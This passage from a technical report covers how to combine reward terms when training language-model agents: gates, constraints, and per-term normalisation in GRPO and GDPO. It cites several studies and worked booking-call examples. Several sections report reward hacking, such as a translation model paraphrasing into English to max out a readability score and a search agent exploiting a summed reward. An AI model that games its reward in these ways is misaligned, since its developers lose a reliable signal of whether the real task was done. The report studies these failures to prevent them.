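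Under the plain sum, held-out accuracy fell between steps 500 and 1,000 while the grounding measure reached about 88 per cent. Verma's book describes an agent that learned to search a lot, but the agent may instead have learned to search too little. The book's log for step 1,000 shows about one query per question. Penalties on tool calls and repeated searches would encourage this, and it's a poor strategy for questions that require facts from several pages. In an earlier experiment, raising the agent's limit to four turns improved its results on such questions by about 15 percentage points.

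The gated reward that replaced the sum was

R = F1 + F1·σ(F1) · (grounding − penalties)

Each secondary term still has its own weight, omitted here. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) rises smoothly from 0 to 1. If F1 is zero, the second part is zero, so a wrong answer gains nothing from being well grounded or efficient. Verma reports that the hacking stopped, and the project's best agents used this reward.

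Verma's measurements come from single runs and are also noisy. The early evaluations used about 36 questions per dataset. If the fall in exact answers from 26.8 to 19.9 per cent was measured that way on six datasets, it would be only about 1.7 times its standard error, which is suggestive but not conclusive. Two later evaluations of a single model, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8 and 23.1 per cent. This difference is larger than the fall, and Verma has not resolved it. The run's later collapse into truncated text is harder to attribute to sampling, but an ungated run among Verma's later ablations did worse without collapsing, so summing the terms does not always lead to collapse.

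### Does the gate need to be smooth?

Verma argues that the gate has to be smooth because a hard switch between 0 and 1 would make the reward non-differentiable and the updates unstable. The claim about differentiation is mistaken. REINFORCE multiplies ∇ log π by the reward and never differentiates the reward itself, so the reward can be discontinuous. F1 already changes in jumps, because changing one word of an answer moves the score by a whole step.

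F1·σ(F1) is the SiLU or Swish function, which neural networks often use between layers. Its particular curve also matters less here because it is close to a straight line for inputs between 0 and 1.

| F1 | Gate, F1·σ(F1) | Gate divided by F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.052 | 0.52 |
| 0.3 | 0.172 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.311 | 0.62 |
| 0.7 | 0.468 | 0.67 |
| 1.0 | 0.731 | 0.73 |

Multiplying by F1 itself would have almost the same effect once the designer had rescaled the other weights. The important property of the gate is that it is zero when F1 is zero. Verma's reasoning is sound on this point, because a completely wrong answer then earns no secondary reward, and training does not push the model towards wrong answers that look well researched.

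A graded gate has an advantage over a hard switch when no rollout in a group is exactly right. The hard switch then gives none of them credit for grounding, while the graded gate still gives more reward to a partly right answer that the passages support than to one that they don't. But an answer with an F1 of 0.3 may be wrong in every way that matters to the user, and the graded gate still gives it nearly a quarter of the secondary reward that a perfect answer would get.

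### A controlled test of a gate

*ParaAgent* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for gating. It trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to find and use software tools. The agent searches a library of tools, writes a plan that lists the ones it will use and their dependency order, then makes the calls. Its reward has three parts: one for correct formatting, one for planning, and one for both the final answer and finding the right tools.

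The planning reward checks the plan against a map of which tools depend on which, but only for the tools the agent chose to list. An agent could leave out a tool that the task requires, plan perfectly for the rest, and score well. Yue and colleagues therefore multiply the planning reward by the score for the final answer, limited to between 0 and 1.

They then trained the agent without this gate but kept the other reward terms. Success on ToolBench, a benchmark of 765 tasks, fell from 49.66 to 40.56 per cent. On API-Bank it fell from 24 to 20 per cent, a difference of only two tasks out of 50.

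When Yue and colleagues removed the planning reward altogether in the same experiment, success on ToolBench was 44.56 per cent, higher than with an ungated planning reward. On API-Bank the order was reversed, by one task. The ToolBench result is consistent with Yue and colleagues' explanation that the ungated reward drew the agent towards tidy but incomplete plans. The agent also used slightly fewer turns without the gate, which fits this explanation.

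The agreement with Verma is useful because the two studies differ in the task, the secondary term and the form of the gate. However, Yue and colleagues trained only one size of model, in a simulated environment, and relied on language-model judges for the training signal.

### What a gate costs

A gate can remove the signal that an agent needs to start learning. Suppose the algorithm compares eight rollouts for each prompt and the agent succeeds 1 per cent of the time. All eight rollouts fail in about 92 per cent of groups (0.99⁸). With a gate, every rollout in such a group scores zero, so every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group. With a sum, the agent could still learn politeness from these groups, because the more polite rollouts would score higher.

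Verma acknowledges this problem and suggests training the model on demonstrations first, giving partial credit for the main goal, or starting with easier tasks. Yue and colleagues used demonstrations, which raised ToolBench success from 22.13 to 31.90 per cent before reinforcement learning began. At that success rate, an agent would fail all eight attempts in only about 5 per cent of groups.

Another problem arises when the gate also applies to penalties. In the gated booking reward, a call that ends in a booking after 40 turns of perfect courtesy earns 1 + 0.5 − 2 = −0.5, while a failed call earns 0. Once a call has passed 30 turns, the assistant earns more by giving up than by completing the booking, even if the caller is about to agree on a time.

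The same can happen with Verma's formula. A perfect answer earns 1 + 0.731s, where s is the weighted total of the secondary terms. If s is below about −1.37, the perfect answer scores less than a completely wrong one. Once s falls below about −1.08, a small improvement to a nearly perfect answer already lowers its reward. Partly right answers can take larger penalties than perfect ones before their reward turns negative.

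It may seem better to gate only the bonuses and always charge the penalties. For the booking assistant, that gives

R = success + success · 0.5·courtesy − 0.05·turns

Ending the call immediately now earns −0.05. An honest attempt loses 0.30 for its six turns and gains 1.35 if it succeeds, so with success probability p it earns 1.35p − 0.30 on average. This beats ending the call only if p is above 18.5 per cent. The threshold is higher than the original sum's 15 per cent because a failed attempt no longer earns anything for courtesy but is still penalised for its turns. A safer repair is to keep the penalties behind the gate and cap them so that the worst success still scores above any failure. Capping the turn penalty at 0.9 would achieve this.

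A gate protects against secondary terms that are too easy to earn, but not against a faulty main term. Because the whole reward depends on the main score, an assistant that can open the gate by filling a slot the caller never wanted collects the success reward and all the secondary rewards.

### Terms that help only up to a point

Sums and gates both keep rewarding a term however high it goes, which is a mistake for many terms. For example, callers like an assistant to thank them once, but not in every sentence. If a term is useful only up to some level, the designer can set that level as a target and stop rewarding increases beyond it.

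In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2, a small language model, to produce the next utterance in a human conversation from a snippet of the transcript. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model trained on people's judgements supplies the reward. The reward in this study had two terms. METEOR, a measure from machine translation, scored how closely the output matched the real next utterance in words, synonyms and phrasing. The intent term was 1 if a classifier put the output in the same category as the real utterance, such as a question or a piece of information, and 0 otherwise.

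The held-out measure averaged six other scores, three for similarity to the real utterance and three for variety and length. When Moskovitz and colleagues trained the model on either reward term alone, the held-out measure rose with the term at first, then fell as the term kept increasing. They call the term's value at the peak its "proxy point".

The researchers chose the held-out scores because those scores showed this reversal, and say they were not trying to model human preferences. The experiment therefore tests what to do about a proxy point once one exists, but gives little idea of how often real reward terms have one, or where.

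### Why proxy points move together

A proxy point measured for one term may be wrong when the reward includes another. A made-up example shows why. Let x and y be the levels of two terms, and let the quality of the output be

Q = x + y − x² − y² − xy

If training on x leaves y at zero, quality peaks at x = 0.5. If it also raises y half as fast as x, quality peaks at x = 0.43. If both rise at the same rate, quality peaks with both at one third, which is also the best combination overall and gives a quality of 0.33. A designer who measured each term while the other stayed at zero would set both targets at 0.5 and get a quality of 0.25, the same as from either term alone.

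Moskovitz and colleagues found such a shift in their dialogue task. They recorded both reward terms and the held-out measure throughout ten training runs, five for each term, and fitted a curved surface that predicted the held-out measure from the two terms. The surface peaked at a METEOR score of 0.23 and an intent score of 0.48, which differed from the two proxy points they had found separately. Targeting the joint levels gave better results than targeting the separate ones.

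### Weights that adjust during training

To hold each term at its target, Moskovitz and colleagues used constrained reinforcement learning. The designer picks one main objective, v₀, and requires every other term vᵢ to reach a threshold θᵢ. The standard method turns this into a single expression:

L = v₀ + μ₁(v₁ − θ₁) + μ₂(v₂ − θ₂)

Each μ is a Lagrange multiplier, which acts as a weight that changes during training. The algorithm alternates between improving the policy under the current weights and updating each weight by

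μᵢ ← μᵢ + η(θᵢ − vᵢ)

where η is a step size. If the METEOR score is 0.20 and the target is 0.23, its weight goes up. Once the score passes 0.23, the weight comes down. If the constraint requires only that the term reach the threshold, the weight stops at zero, and the term may drift higher as a side effect of something else. If the constraint requires the term to equal the threshold, the weight can become negative and push the term back down.

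The main objective in their most successful versions was to stay close to the original model, as measured by KL divergence, which grows as the trained model's output probabilities move away from the original's. The trained model was therefore meant to change only as much as needed to reach the two targets.

One study compared several methods over five runs each, using the same number of preliminary runs to tune the fixed weights as to find the proxy points. Two constrained methods did best on the held-out measure. The one that required the terms to equal their targets did slightly better than the one that required them only to reach the targets, perhaps because the looser rule let the intent score keep rising past its proxy point. When training lasted three times as long, the constrained method also did better than the fixed weights, which suited only the training length used to tune them.

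The seemingly natural version, which maximised both terms but constrained them not to exceed their targets, performed worse. Moskovitz and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. The main objective pushes the terms up while the constraints push them down, so the weights have to swing back and forth to balance them.

Success also depended on accurate targets. With targets 10 per cent too low, the model improved faster at first but levelled off at a lower score. With targets 10 per cent too high, it kept optimising the two terms past the point where they were useful, and the results were worse. A designer who can't locate the proxy point to within 10 per cent may gain little from the method.

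Finding it requires a trusted, held-out measure of quality, which in practice often means asking people. Moskovitz and colleagues reduced this work with a search that adjusts the targets during a single run, checking that measure each time. The search worked well, but it involved only two terms and a small range of achievable targets, so it may have started near a good answer. They call for tests on more terms and other tasks.

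### Why the weights can oscillate

The three policies from earlier, which score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45), show what can go wrong. Suppose the second term has weight μ, and the designer wants to maximise the first term while keeping the second at 0.45 or more on average.

While μ is below 1, the first policy scores higher and the second term is 0, so μ rises by 0.45η at each step. Once μ passes 1, the second policy scores higher and the second term is 1, so μ falls by 0.55η at each step until the first policy scores higher again. Over a long run, the agent spends 45 per cent of its time on the second policy, so the second term averages 0.45, as the designer specified. But the designer has to deploy whichever policy training ends on, and that will be one of the two extremes.

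Fixing the weight at its ideal value doesn't help. At μ = 1 both extremes earn 1, so the agent has no incentive to settle on the right mixture of them, and the balanced policy earns only 0.9. Moskovitz and colleagues point out more generally that even the best possible multipliers, if held fixed, may not lead training to the solution, and that the usual guarantees cover only the average over training.

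A KL penalty, which subtracts a cost for moving away from a reference model, can break the tie. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, give the formula for the best policy at any fixed weights:

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(S(x, y)/β)

Here π_ref is the reference model, S is the weighted reward for response y to prompt x, and β is the strength of the penalty. With this penalty, a small change in a weight shifts the probabilities slightly, whereas without it the change could switch the agent from one extreme to the other.

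Even so, the simple updates may fail to settle. Li, Ju and Shroff illustrate this with a problem in which one player raises a product by changing x while the other lowers it by changing y. In the simplest case, each step is

x ← x + αy  and  y ← y − αx

with both new values computed from the old ones. The solution is at x = y = 0. Multiplying out the squares shows that each step makes x² + y² larger by a factor of 1 + α², so the two values circle the solution and slowly spiral away from it. With α at 0.1, the squared distance doubles about every 70 steps.

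Li, Ju and Shroff's remedy is to anticipate the next update. In the version they tested on a language model, the multiplier's update replaces the latest gradient g with 2g minus the previous gradient. If a safety score is below its threshold but rising fast, its weight goes up by less than usual, which reduces the overshoot. For their full algorithm, they prove that the final policy itself converges to the solution, and that a bound on its distance from the solution shrinks by a constant factor at each step. The proof assumes that some policy can satisfy every constraint with a margin, that rewards are bounded, and that the reference model gives every possible response some probability. For neural networks, they prove only that training reaches a neighbourhood of the solution, whose size depends on the errors in the policy updates.

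### Later uses of constrained training

The most common use of constraints in this literature is for safety. Li, Ju and Shroff describe Safe RLHF, which maximises a model's helpfulness while keeping its expected safety cost below a limit. It alternates between updating the policy and updating the multiplier, which takes little compute but can oscillate. Multi-shot methods train the policy almost to completion before each change to the multiplier, which is more stable but takes a lot of compute. One-shot methods use the formula above to calculate the multipliers in advance, then train the model once, but a real network may not be able to match the formula's ideal policy.

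Li, Ju and Shroff compared their method with the ordinary one on a 7-billion-parameter model trained for helpfulness under a safety constraint. Their method met the constraint and kept a competitive helpfulness score, while the ordinary method ended with worse safety. They chose large step sizes to make the ordinary method unstable, so the result shows that their method tolerates bad settings better but leaves open how the two compare when well tuned. The final evaluation also used proxy models of helpfulness and safety, so it can't show whether people would find the responses safer.

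An independent test of the threshold idea was less favourable. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller proxies to imitate it. They then trained a language model on a proxy, with the method of Moskovitz and colleagues as one of several baselines. They found that the constraint held the proxy's score near its threshold, but the larger model's score kept changing and the training was unstable.

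One reason may be that a proxy's score is more reliable for some responses than for others. Dai and colleagues paired responses from the trained model with responses from the original and checked which of each pair the proxy scored higher. When the new response used only wording that was plausible given the proxy's training data, the proxy's choice matched the larger model's 75.91 per cent of the time. Otherwise it matched 58.10 per cent of the time, not much better than chance. A policy can therefore hold its score steady while producing responses for which the score is almost meaningless. Dai and colleagues were promoting their own method, and they constrained a single reward, so their experiment doesn't test how well multipliers balance several terms. It does suggest that a designer should keep checking a held-out measure after the proxy has reached its target.

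A constraint on a reward term also applies to its average score across rollouts. An assistant required to average 0.6 for courtesy could be curt on 44 per cent of its calls, scoring 0.1, if it scored 1.0 on the rest. If every call has to meet the standard, the designer needs a rule that applies within each rollout, such as a gate.

These forms can be combined. For example, a designer might gate the courtesy term so that it counts only after a booking, and use a constraint to limit average call length. The table below gives the conditions that suit each form.

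| Form | Use it when | What it requires | Main risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Terms can trade against one another at a rate the designer can defend, and the agent already succeeds fairly often | A weight for each term, checked against cheap behaviours | A secondary term that pays without the main goal; balanced behaviour that no weights select |
| Gate | Secondary terms have value only if the task succeeds | A trustworthy main score that is often above zero | No signal when all rollouts fail; penalties that make a success score below a failure |
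| Constraint | A term helps only up to a level, or an average has to stay within a limit | A threshold, and a held-out measure with which to find and recheck it | Oscillating weights; badly placed thresholds; acceptable averages that include bad rollouts |

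## How the training algorithm can silence a term

A reward formula determines each rollout's score, but the policy learns from advantages, which the training algorithm calculates from those scores. A term can look important in the formula and still have almost no effect on the advantages.

### From rewards to advantages

Most research on this problem concerns GRPO, which compares several rollouts for the same prompt. If R is a rollout's total reward, its advantage is

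A = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

and GRPO uses it for every token in that rollout. The four booking calls differed from their mean reward by +0.40, −0.15, −0.45 and +0.20. Dividing by the standard deviation, 0.326, gives advantages of +1.23 for the proper booking, −0.46 for the one with long pleasantries, −1.38 for ending the call and +0.61 for the curt booking.

Dividing by the standard deviation puts every group on the same scale, so the advantages would have been the same if all four rewards had been a hundred times smaller. But the mean and standard deviation are computed only from the total rewards, so the advantages don't depend on which terms produced the differences.

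### Terms that vary by different amounts

Suppose the terms are independent and term k has standard deviation σk within a group, after weighting. The advantage is the total reward minus one constant and divided by another, so a term's correlation with the advantage equals its correlation with the total. Independent terms have no covariance with one another, so term k's covariance with the total is its own variance, σk². The total's variance is the sum of all the variances, Σσ². Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

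correlation = σk² / (σk · √Σσ²) = σk / √Σσ²

A reward might have two terms, each with a weight of 1. One is a success score that half the rollouts earn, so its standard deviation is 0.5. The other is a courtesy judge's score, which is 0.65 for half the calls and 0.75 for the other half, so its standard deviation is 0.05. Then √Σσ² is 0.5025, and the terms' correlations with the advantage are 0.995 and 0.0995. Squaring the correlations gives each term's share of the variation in the advantage, which is 99 per cent for success and 1 per cent for courtesy. This can easily happen in practice, and a designer might think the terms counted equally because their weights are equal.

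In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this result for terms that are not independent. The correlation's numerator changes from σk² to σk² + X, where X is the sum of term k's covariances with the other terms. If X is less than −σk², the correlation is negative, and the update tends to favour rollouts that do worse on that term. Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, has the same correlations, because the division only rescales the group's advantages.

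Ichihara and colleagues tested the consequences by training three small language models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. One reward term was BLEURT, a learned measure of translation accuracy, and the other was jReadability, which scores how easy Japanese text is to read. Readability scores varied more than accuracy scores during training. For a measure not used in the reward, another language model compared each translation with one from the untrained model.

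Under GRPO, the Llama model's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90, while its accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The judge preferred its translations to the untrained model's only 35.6 per cent of the time. The model had learned to paraphrase sentences in simple English instead of translating them, because jReadability gave very high scores to text without Japanese characters. The other two models also lost accuracy, although the judge still preferred them to their untrained versions.

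*MO-GRPO* fixes this by subtracting each term's mean and dividing by its standard deviation before adding the terms together. If K terms are uncorrelated, each has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage, or 0.71 for two terms. With this change, Llama scored 0.66 for accuracy and 0.69 for readability, and the judge preferred it 68.8 per cent of the time. The other two models also did better than under GRPO.

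A second experiment, on translation into Chinese, shows that much of the problem came from the readability term itself. The share of Llama's outputs that were not in Chinese rose from 14.7 per cent before training to 68.7 per cent after GRPO, but fell to 5.6 per cent after MO-GRPO. Ichihara and colleagues then added a large penalty for output in the wrong language. With ordinary GRPO, the penalty cut this share to 1.2 per cent and raised the judge's preference for the trained model from 33.2 to 71.5 per cent. MO-GRPO reached 71.7 per cent without the penalty and 74.0 per cent with it. Fixing the faulty term therefore helped about as much as balancing the terms. On translation from German and Russian into English, where GRPO had not gone wrong, MO-GRPO changed the scores very little.

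### Differences that disappear in the total

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, describe another way GRPO loses information. Suppose each prompt has two rollouts and the reward has two terms, each worth 0 or 1. In one group, the first rollout earns nothing and the second earns one of the terms. In another group, the first rollout again earns nothing, but the second earns both terms. The table uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of rollouts.

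| Total rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | GRPO advantages | Advantages if each term is normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.707 | −0.707, +0.707 | −0.707, +0.707 |
| 0 and 2 | 1 | 1.414 | −0.707, +0.707 | −1.414, +1.414 |

GRPO treats the two groups identically, although a rollout that satisfies both terms should arguably be reinforced more strongly than one that satisfies a single term. Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO) preserves the difference. It normalises each term within the group, adds the results, and then normalises the sums across the whole batch of prompts. The batch normalisation stops the advantages from growing as the designer adds terms, and some of Liu and colleagues' runs failed to converge without it. Because it uses one divisor for the whole batch, the second group still gets twice the advantage of the first.

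GDPO's first two steps are the same as MO-GRPO's, and they don't recover every lost distinction. Liu and colleagues give the example of three rollouts that score 1, 1, 0 on one term and 0, 0, 1 on the other. Every total is 1, so GRPO's advantages are all zero. With equal weights, GDPO's normalised scores also cancel when added, because the two sets are exact opposites. Liu and colleagues write that GDPO's advantages would not be zero, but this is true only of each term separately.

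More generally, *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves that GRPO treats a rollout the same way whatever its mix of component rewards, as long as the weighted total is the same. This is a fault only if the weights are rough guesses, because rollouts with equal totals should be treated equally when the weights express what the designer wants.

### GDPO's results

Liu and colleagues first trained two small Qwen models to call software tools. One reward term gave 0 or 1 for format, and the other gave −3 to 3 for correct calls. Averaged over five runs, the smaller model's accuracy was 32.81 per cent with GDPO and 30.18 per cent with GRPO, and its rate of correct formatting was 80.66 per cent with GDPO and 76.33 per cent with GRPO. The larger model gained less. When they used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, the smaller model never learned the format, scoring 0 per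 cent.

In mathematics, the reward terms were for a correct answer and for a response of at most 4,000 tokens. Across three models and five benchmarks, models trained with GDPO gave fewer overlong responses than those trained with GRPO in all 15 comparisons. They were more accurate in ten, less accurate in four and equally accurate in one. The largest gain was on AIME, a set of competition problems, but it needs to be compared with the models' scores before training.

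| Model | AIME accuracy before training | After GRPO | After GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |

On these problems, GDPO recovered some of the accuracy lost to training for brevity, but no model ended more accurate than it started. With either algorithm, the 1.5B model reached nearly the full length score within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell. Correctness then recovered further under GDPO, but under GRPO it began to decline after about 400 steps.

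Reducing the length term's weight to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference, but gating it on a correct answer had a larger effect. With GDPO and the gate, the 7B model reached 57.7 per cent on AIME, above its starting score, although the share of overlong responses rose from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent. The gate added 4.6 percentage points to GDPO's accuracy, while switching from GRPO to GDPO without the gate had added 2.9.

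For code generation, Liu and colleagues used a reward that combined the share of tests passed with a gated length term. Models trained with GDPO passed more tests than those trained with GRPO on all four benchmarks, by 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points. When a third term was added for code that ran without errors, the pass rates were about equal, but the GDPO models wrote programs with fewer bugs and gave overlong responses less often.

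### Saturated terms

Some terms don't vary within a group. If every booking call succeeds, each success score equals the group mean, so subtracting the mean leaves zero and the advantages depend only on courtesy and turns. GRPO still divides by the group's standard deviation, so even small differences in courtesy and turns produce full-sized advantages.

A saturated term also does little to prevent changes that would lower its score. Suppose the assistant stops confirming the date, which saves turns but occasionally loses a booking. The success term discourages this only in groups that contain a failed call. If 1 per cent of calls fail and each group has eight calls, about 92 per cent of groups contain no failure, and in all of those the turn penalty favours the shorter calls. Likewise, when every answer in a group is wrong, as increasingly happened in Yuan and colleagues' mathematics runs,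 only the format and length terms have any effect.

Normalising each term separately can't make a constant term affect training, since its deviations from the mean are all zero. But it does strengthen a nearly saturated term. If one call in a group of eight fails, its normalised success score is −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38 each, however small the term's original weight.

Under GDPO, a reward term keeps its full influence in any group where it still varies, as Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*. This may be undesirable for a term such as format, which might already average 0.98 out of 1. They multiply each term's weight by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the term's average score across the batch, as a fraction of its range, and γ controls the strength of the discount. With γ at 1, a format term at 0.98 keeps 2% of its weight, while a correctness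 term at 0.40 keeps 60%. On mathematics tasks, the discount improved correctness over GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons, though each configuration had only one training run.

The same discount could be dangerous for a safety term. If 99 per cent of rollouts are safe, the discount cuts the term's weight to a hundredth, although the unsafe 1 per cent may matter most. Even without a discount, normalisation doesn't guarantee that the algorithm discourages unsafe rollouts. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a paper on caregiver agents, notes that a rollout with a safety violation can still get a positive advantage under GDPO if its other scores are high enough. In a group of ten with one violation, the unsafe rollout gets −3 for safety. If there are four other equally weighted terms, an average of more than +0.75 on them would outweigh it. A designer who wants to rule this out could put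 the other terms behind a safety gate.

### When equal influence is the wrong aim

Normalising terms separately gives each a similar amount of influence, even if a term varies little because it contains little information. Suppose accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.5, and a style judge's scores vary purely at random with a standard deviation of 0.05. In a plain sum, the judge's noise makes up 1 per cent of the variance in the advantage. After normalisation, it makes up half, and accuracy's correlation with the advantage falls from 0.995 to 0.71.

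*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related effect for whole rewards in GRPO. Dividing by a small standard deviation amplifies sampling noise, and the minimum amount of noise in the update grows in inverse proportion to the reward's variance. Software usually adds a small constant to the divisor, but this mainly prevents division by zero. With a constant of one millionth, as in *MO-GRPO*'s sample code, courtesy scores that differ by a thousandth would still produce full-sized advantages.

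Normalisation can also help when a reward term is noisy. Ichihara and colleagues tested an agent that had to choose among 50 options using three reward terms, each of which depended on how good the option was. The term with the most variance was also by far the noisiest. GRPO learned mostly from this term, because high variance gives a term more influence even when it comes from noise. MO-GRPO gave the cleaner terms more influence and found a better policy faster.

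Normalisation also changes the trade-offs that the designer set between terms. Any positive weight applied to a term before normalisation cancels out, because it multiplies both the deviation and the standard deviation. GDPO therefore applies weights after normalisation, where they control each term's influence but no longer fix the penalty for an extra turn. In the booking example, the number of turns has a standard deviation of about 7.3. In a group with a standard deviation of 1, the penalty for an extra turn would be about seven times as large.

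With equal weights after normalisation, the four booking calls get advantages of +1.20, +0.20, −1.04 and −0.36 before the batch step. The curt booking's advantage has changed from positive to negative, and that of the booking with twenty turns of pleasantries has changed from negative to positive. A designer who chose the original weights carefully would not want these reversals.

If two terms conflict, equal influence may mean that neither improves. Ichihara and colleagues trained models to follow instructions with one term that tended to favour long answers and another that rewarded matching a reference length. GRPO raised the first and lowered the second, while MO-GRPO left both close to where they started. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome for opposed objectives, but a designer would see the same result if training had achieved nothing.

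### Verma's failed trial

Verma tried to improve the search agent by normalising its five terms separately. The book calls this method GDPO, for Group-Decomposed Policy Optimization, and Verma distinguishes it from the NVIDIA method with the same initials, developed by Liu and colleagues. None of four versions beat the agent trained on a single gated reward. The first failed, and the second was unstable. The third ran out of memory around step 213 without having learned anything, and the fourth had still learned nothing by about step 250.

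Verma's main explanation is that the terms were correlated, so their signals partly cancelled. For example, an agent that searches more may find better support for its answer, but it also receives a larger penalty for tool calls. This conflict exists in a plain sum too, so correlation alone can't explain the failure. A more convincing explanation, given in the book's appendix, is that normalisation diluted the correctness signal. With five uncorrelated terms of equal weight, correctness would account for only a fifth of the variation in the advantage, and the three penalties together for three fifths.

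The comparison can't show which explanation is right, because the successful agent combined its gated reward with a method for keeping the policy's outputs varied, and because Verma didn't record the best scores for the first two failed versions. Verma suggests that separate normalisation might work where the terms are uncorrelated. It may still work for some search agents, since *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses NVIDIA's GDPO to train one.

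### Later tests of separate normalisation

Other groups have had mixed results. *Two is better than one* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with two reward terms and changed only whether it normalised them before or after adding them. Accuracy stayed at its peak when each term was normalised first, but peaked early and then gradually fell when the terms were added first. In image generation, *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) found that training on either of two rewards alone made the other worse, while GDPO improved both.

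Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) found less benefit from GDPO in *CorrGRPO*, which proposes a competing method. They trained coding models of four sizes with seven reward terms. Average scores under GDPO and GRPO were within 0.2 percentage points for the three smaller models, and GDPO was 1.6 points ahead for the largest. Their own method had a higher average than both at every size. It keeps GRPO's summed reward and changes only the divisor for each group, so within a group each term has the same correlation with the advantage as under GRPO. If the method's gains hold up, they must come from changing how much weight each group gets.

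*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues more broadly that GDPO still combines the terms into one advantage before each update, so it still weights them implicitly, and conflicting terms can still interfere with one another. The booking example below shows such a conflict.

### Checks to run before training

A designer can look for these problems by running the starting policy on a few hundred prompts, using the same group size as in training, and saving every term's score for every rollout. Three measurements are useful:

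1. **The standard deviation of each weighted term within groups.** Scores that vary a lot between prompts may hardly vary between rollouts for the same prompt, so calculate this for each group and then average.
2. **The share of groups in which each term is constant.** Count groups stuck at the top of the scale separately from those stuck at the bottom. For a term that each rollout independently earns with probability p, the expected share is pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ, where G is the group size. With p at 0.9 and eight rollouts, it is 43 per cent.
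3. **The correlation of each term with the final advantage.** Use the advantages that the optimiser will receive, after all normalisation, and give penalties their minus sign.

For the four booking calls, the first and third measurements are as follows.

| Weighted term | Standard deviation | Correlation with advantage under GRPO | Correlation if each term is normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
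| Turn penalty | 0.36 | 0.03 | −0.36 |
| Courtesy | 0.16 | −0.18 | 0.45 |

The turn penalty varies nearly as much as success but has almost no correlation with GRPO's advantages, because the other terms cancel out its effects. Courtesy has a negative correlation, so training on this group would tend to favour ruder calls. Normalising the terms first corrects that but favours longer calls instead. A real decision would require averaging over many groups rather than relying on four invented calls, but the example shows why the standard deviations alone are not enough.

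If a term varies little, the designer should find out why before amplifying it. If a judge scores the term, the designer can have it score the same rollouts twice. If the two scores for the same rollout differ about as much as scores for different rollouts, the variation is mostly noise, and a better judge will help more than a larger weight. If the scores are repeatable and the term matters, the designer can raise its weight or normalise it. A term whose scores stay near the minimum may need easier prompts or partial credit.

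These measurements need to be repeated during training because a term can saturate quickly. In Liu and colleagues' mathematics runs, the length term saturated within about 100 steps.

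## Rewards for dialogue agents that book, negotiate, teach and speak

Conversation is hard to score with one number. An assistant usually gets a success signal only at the end of a call, and that signal doesn't show which utterances helped. Comparing each utterance with a model answer penalises other wordings that would have worked equally well. The other speaker also reacts. A caller who hears the same question three times may hang up, and an assistant trained with a simulated caller who never hangs up won't learn to avoid repeating itself. Designers add reward terms to address these problems, and since the 1990s they have learned a lot about what each term does.

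### Fitting the weights to callers' ratings

In 1997, Walker, Litman and colleagues published *PARADISE*, a framework for evaluating spoken dialogue systems. An earlier comparison of two train-timetable systems had found that one completed more enquiries but took about twice as long. Nobody could say which difference mattered more. Walker and colleagues proposed asking callers how satisfied they were, then using linear regression to find the weights that best predicted their ratings:

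Performance = α·N(κ) − w1·N(c1) − ... − wn·N(cn)

Each c is a cost, such as the number of utterances. The function N subtracts a measure's mean and divides by its standard deviation, as MO-GRPO does with reward terms, so the weights can be compared directly. Task success is κ, which corrects for lucky guesses:

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

P(A) is the share of facts, such as the departure city, that the system and caller conveyed correctly, and P(E) is the share they would get right by chance. Perfect communication gives a κ of 1, and chance-level communication gives 0.

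The paper illustrates the method with invented data for 16 callers, eight for each of two systems. The regression gave

Performance = 0.40·N(κ) − 0.78·N(repairs)

where repairs are utterances spent on correcting misunderstandings. Reducing repairs by one standard deviation therefore raised predicted satisfaction almost twice as much as improving success by one standard deviation. In the original units, raising κ from 0 to 1 was worth about 18 fewer repair utterances. System A was more successful, with an average κ of 0.83 against 0.66 for system B, but its callers spent 27 utterances on repairs against 10. B therefore had the higher predicted performance, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

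The total number of utterances was left out of the formula because it had a correlation of 0.91 with repairs and added little to the prediction. The regression describes calls made by existing systems, so such correlations may not hold once the formula is used as a reward to train a new system. Later booking systems commonly used a simpler reward with hand-set weights, which gave a bonus for success and a small penalty per turn. Turns are easy to count and may track repairs closely in recorded calls, but an agent in training can break that link, as the booking assistant would by no longer confirming dates.

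Walker and colleagues warned against applying a fitted formula to other systems or tasks without testing it there. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) describes later tests of PARADISE on three real systems, for email, voice dialling and train timetables. Predictions were much better for the timetable system than for the dialling system, and the method could not distinguish between groups of users. According to *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), researchers now use PARADISE mostly as a baseline for newer methods.

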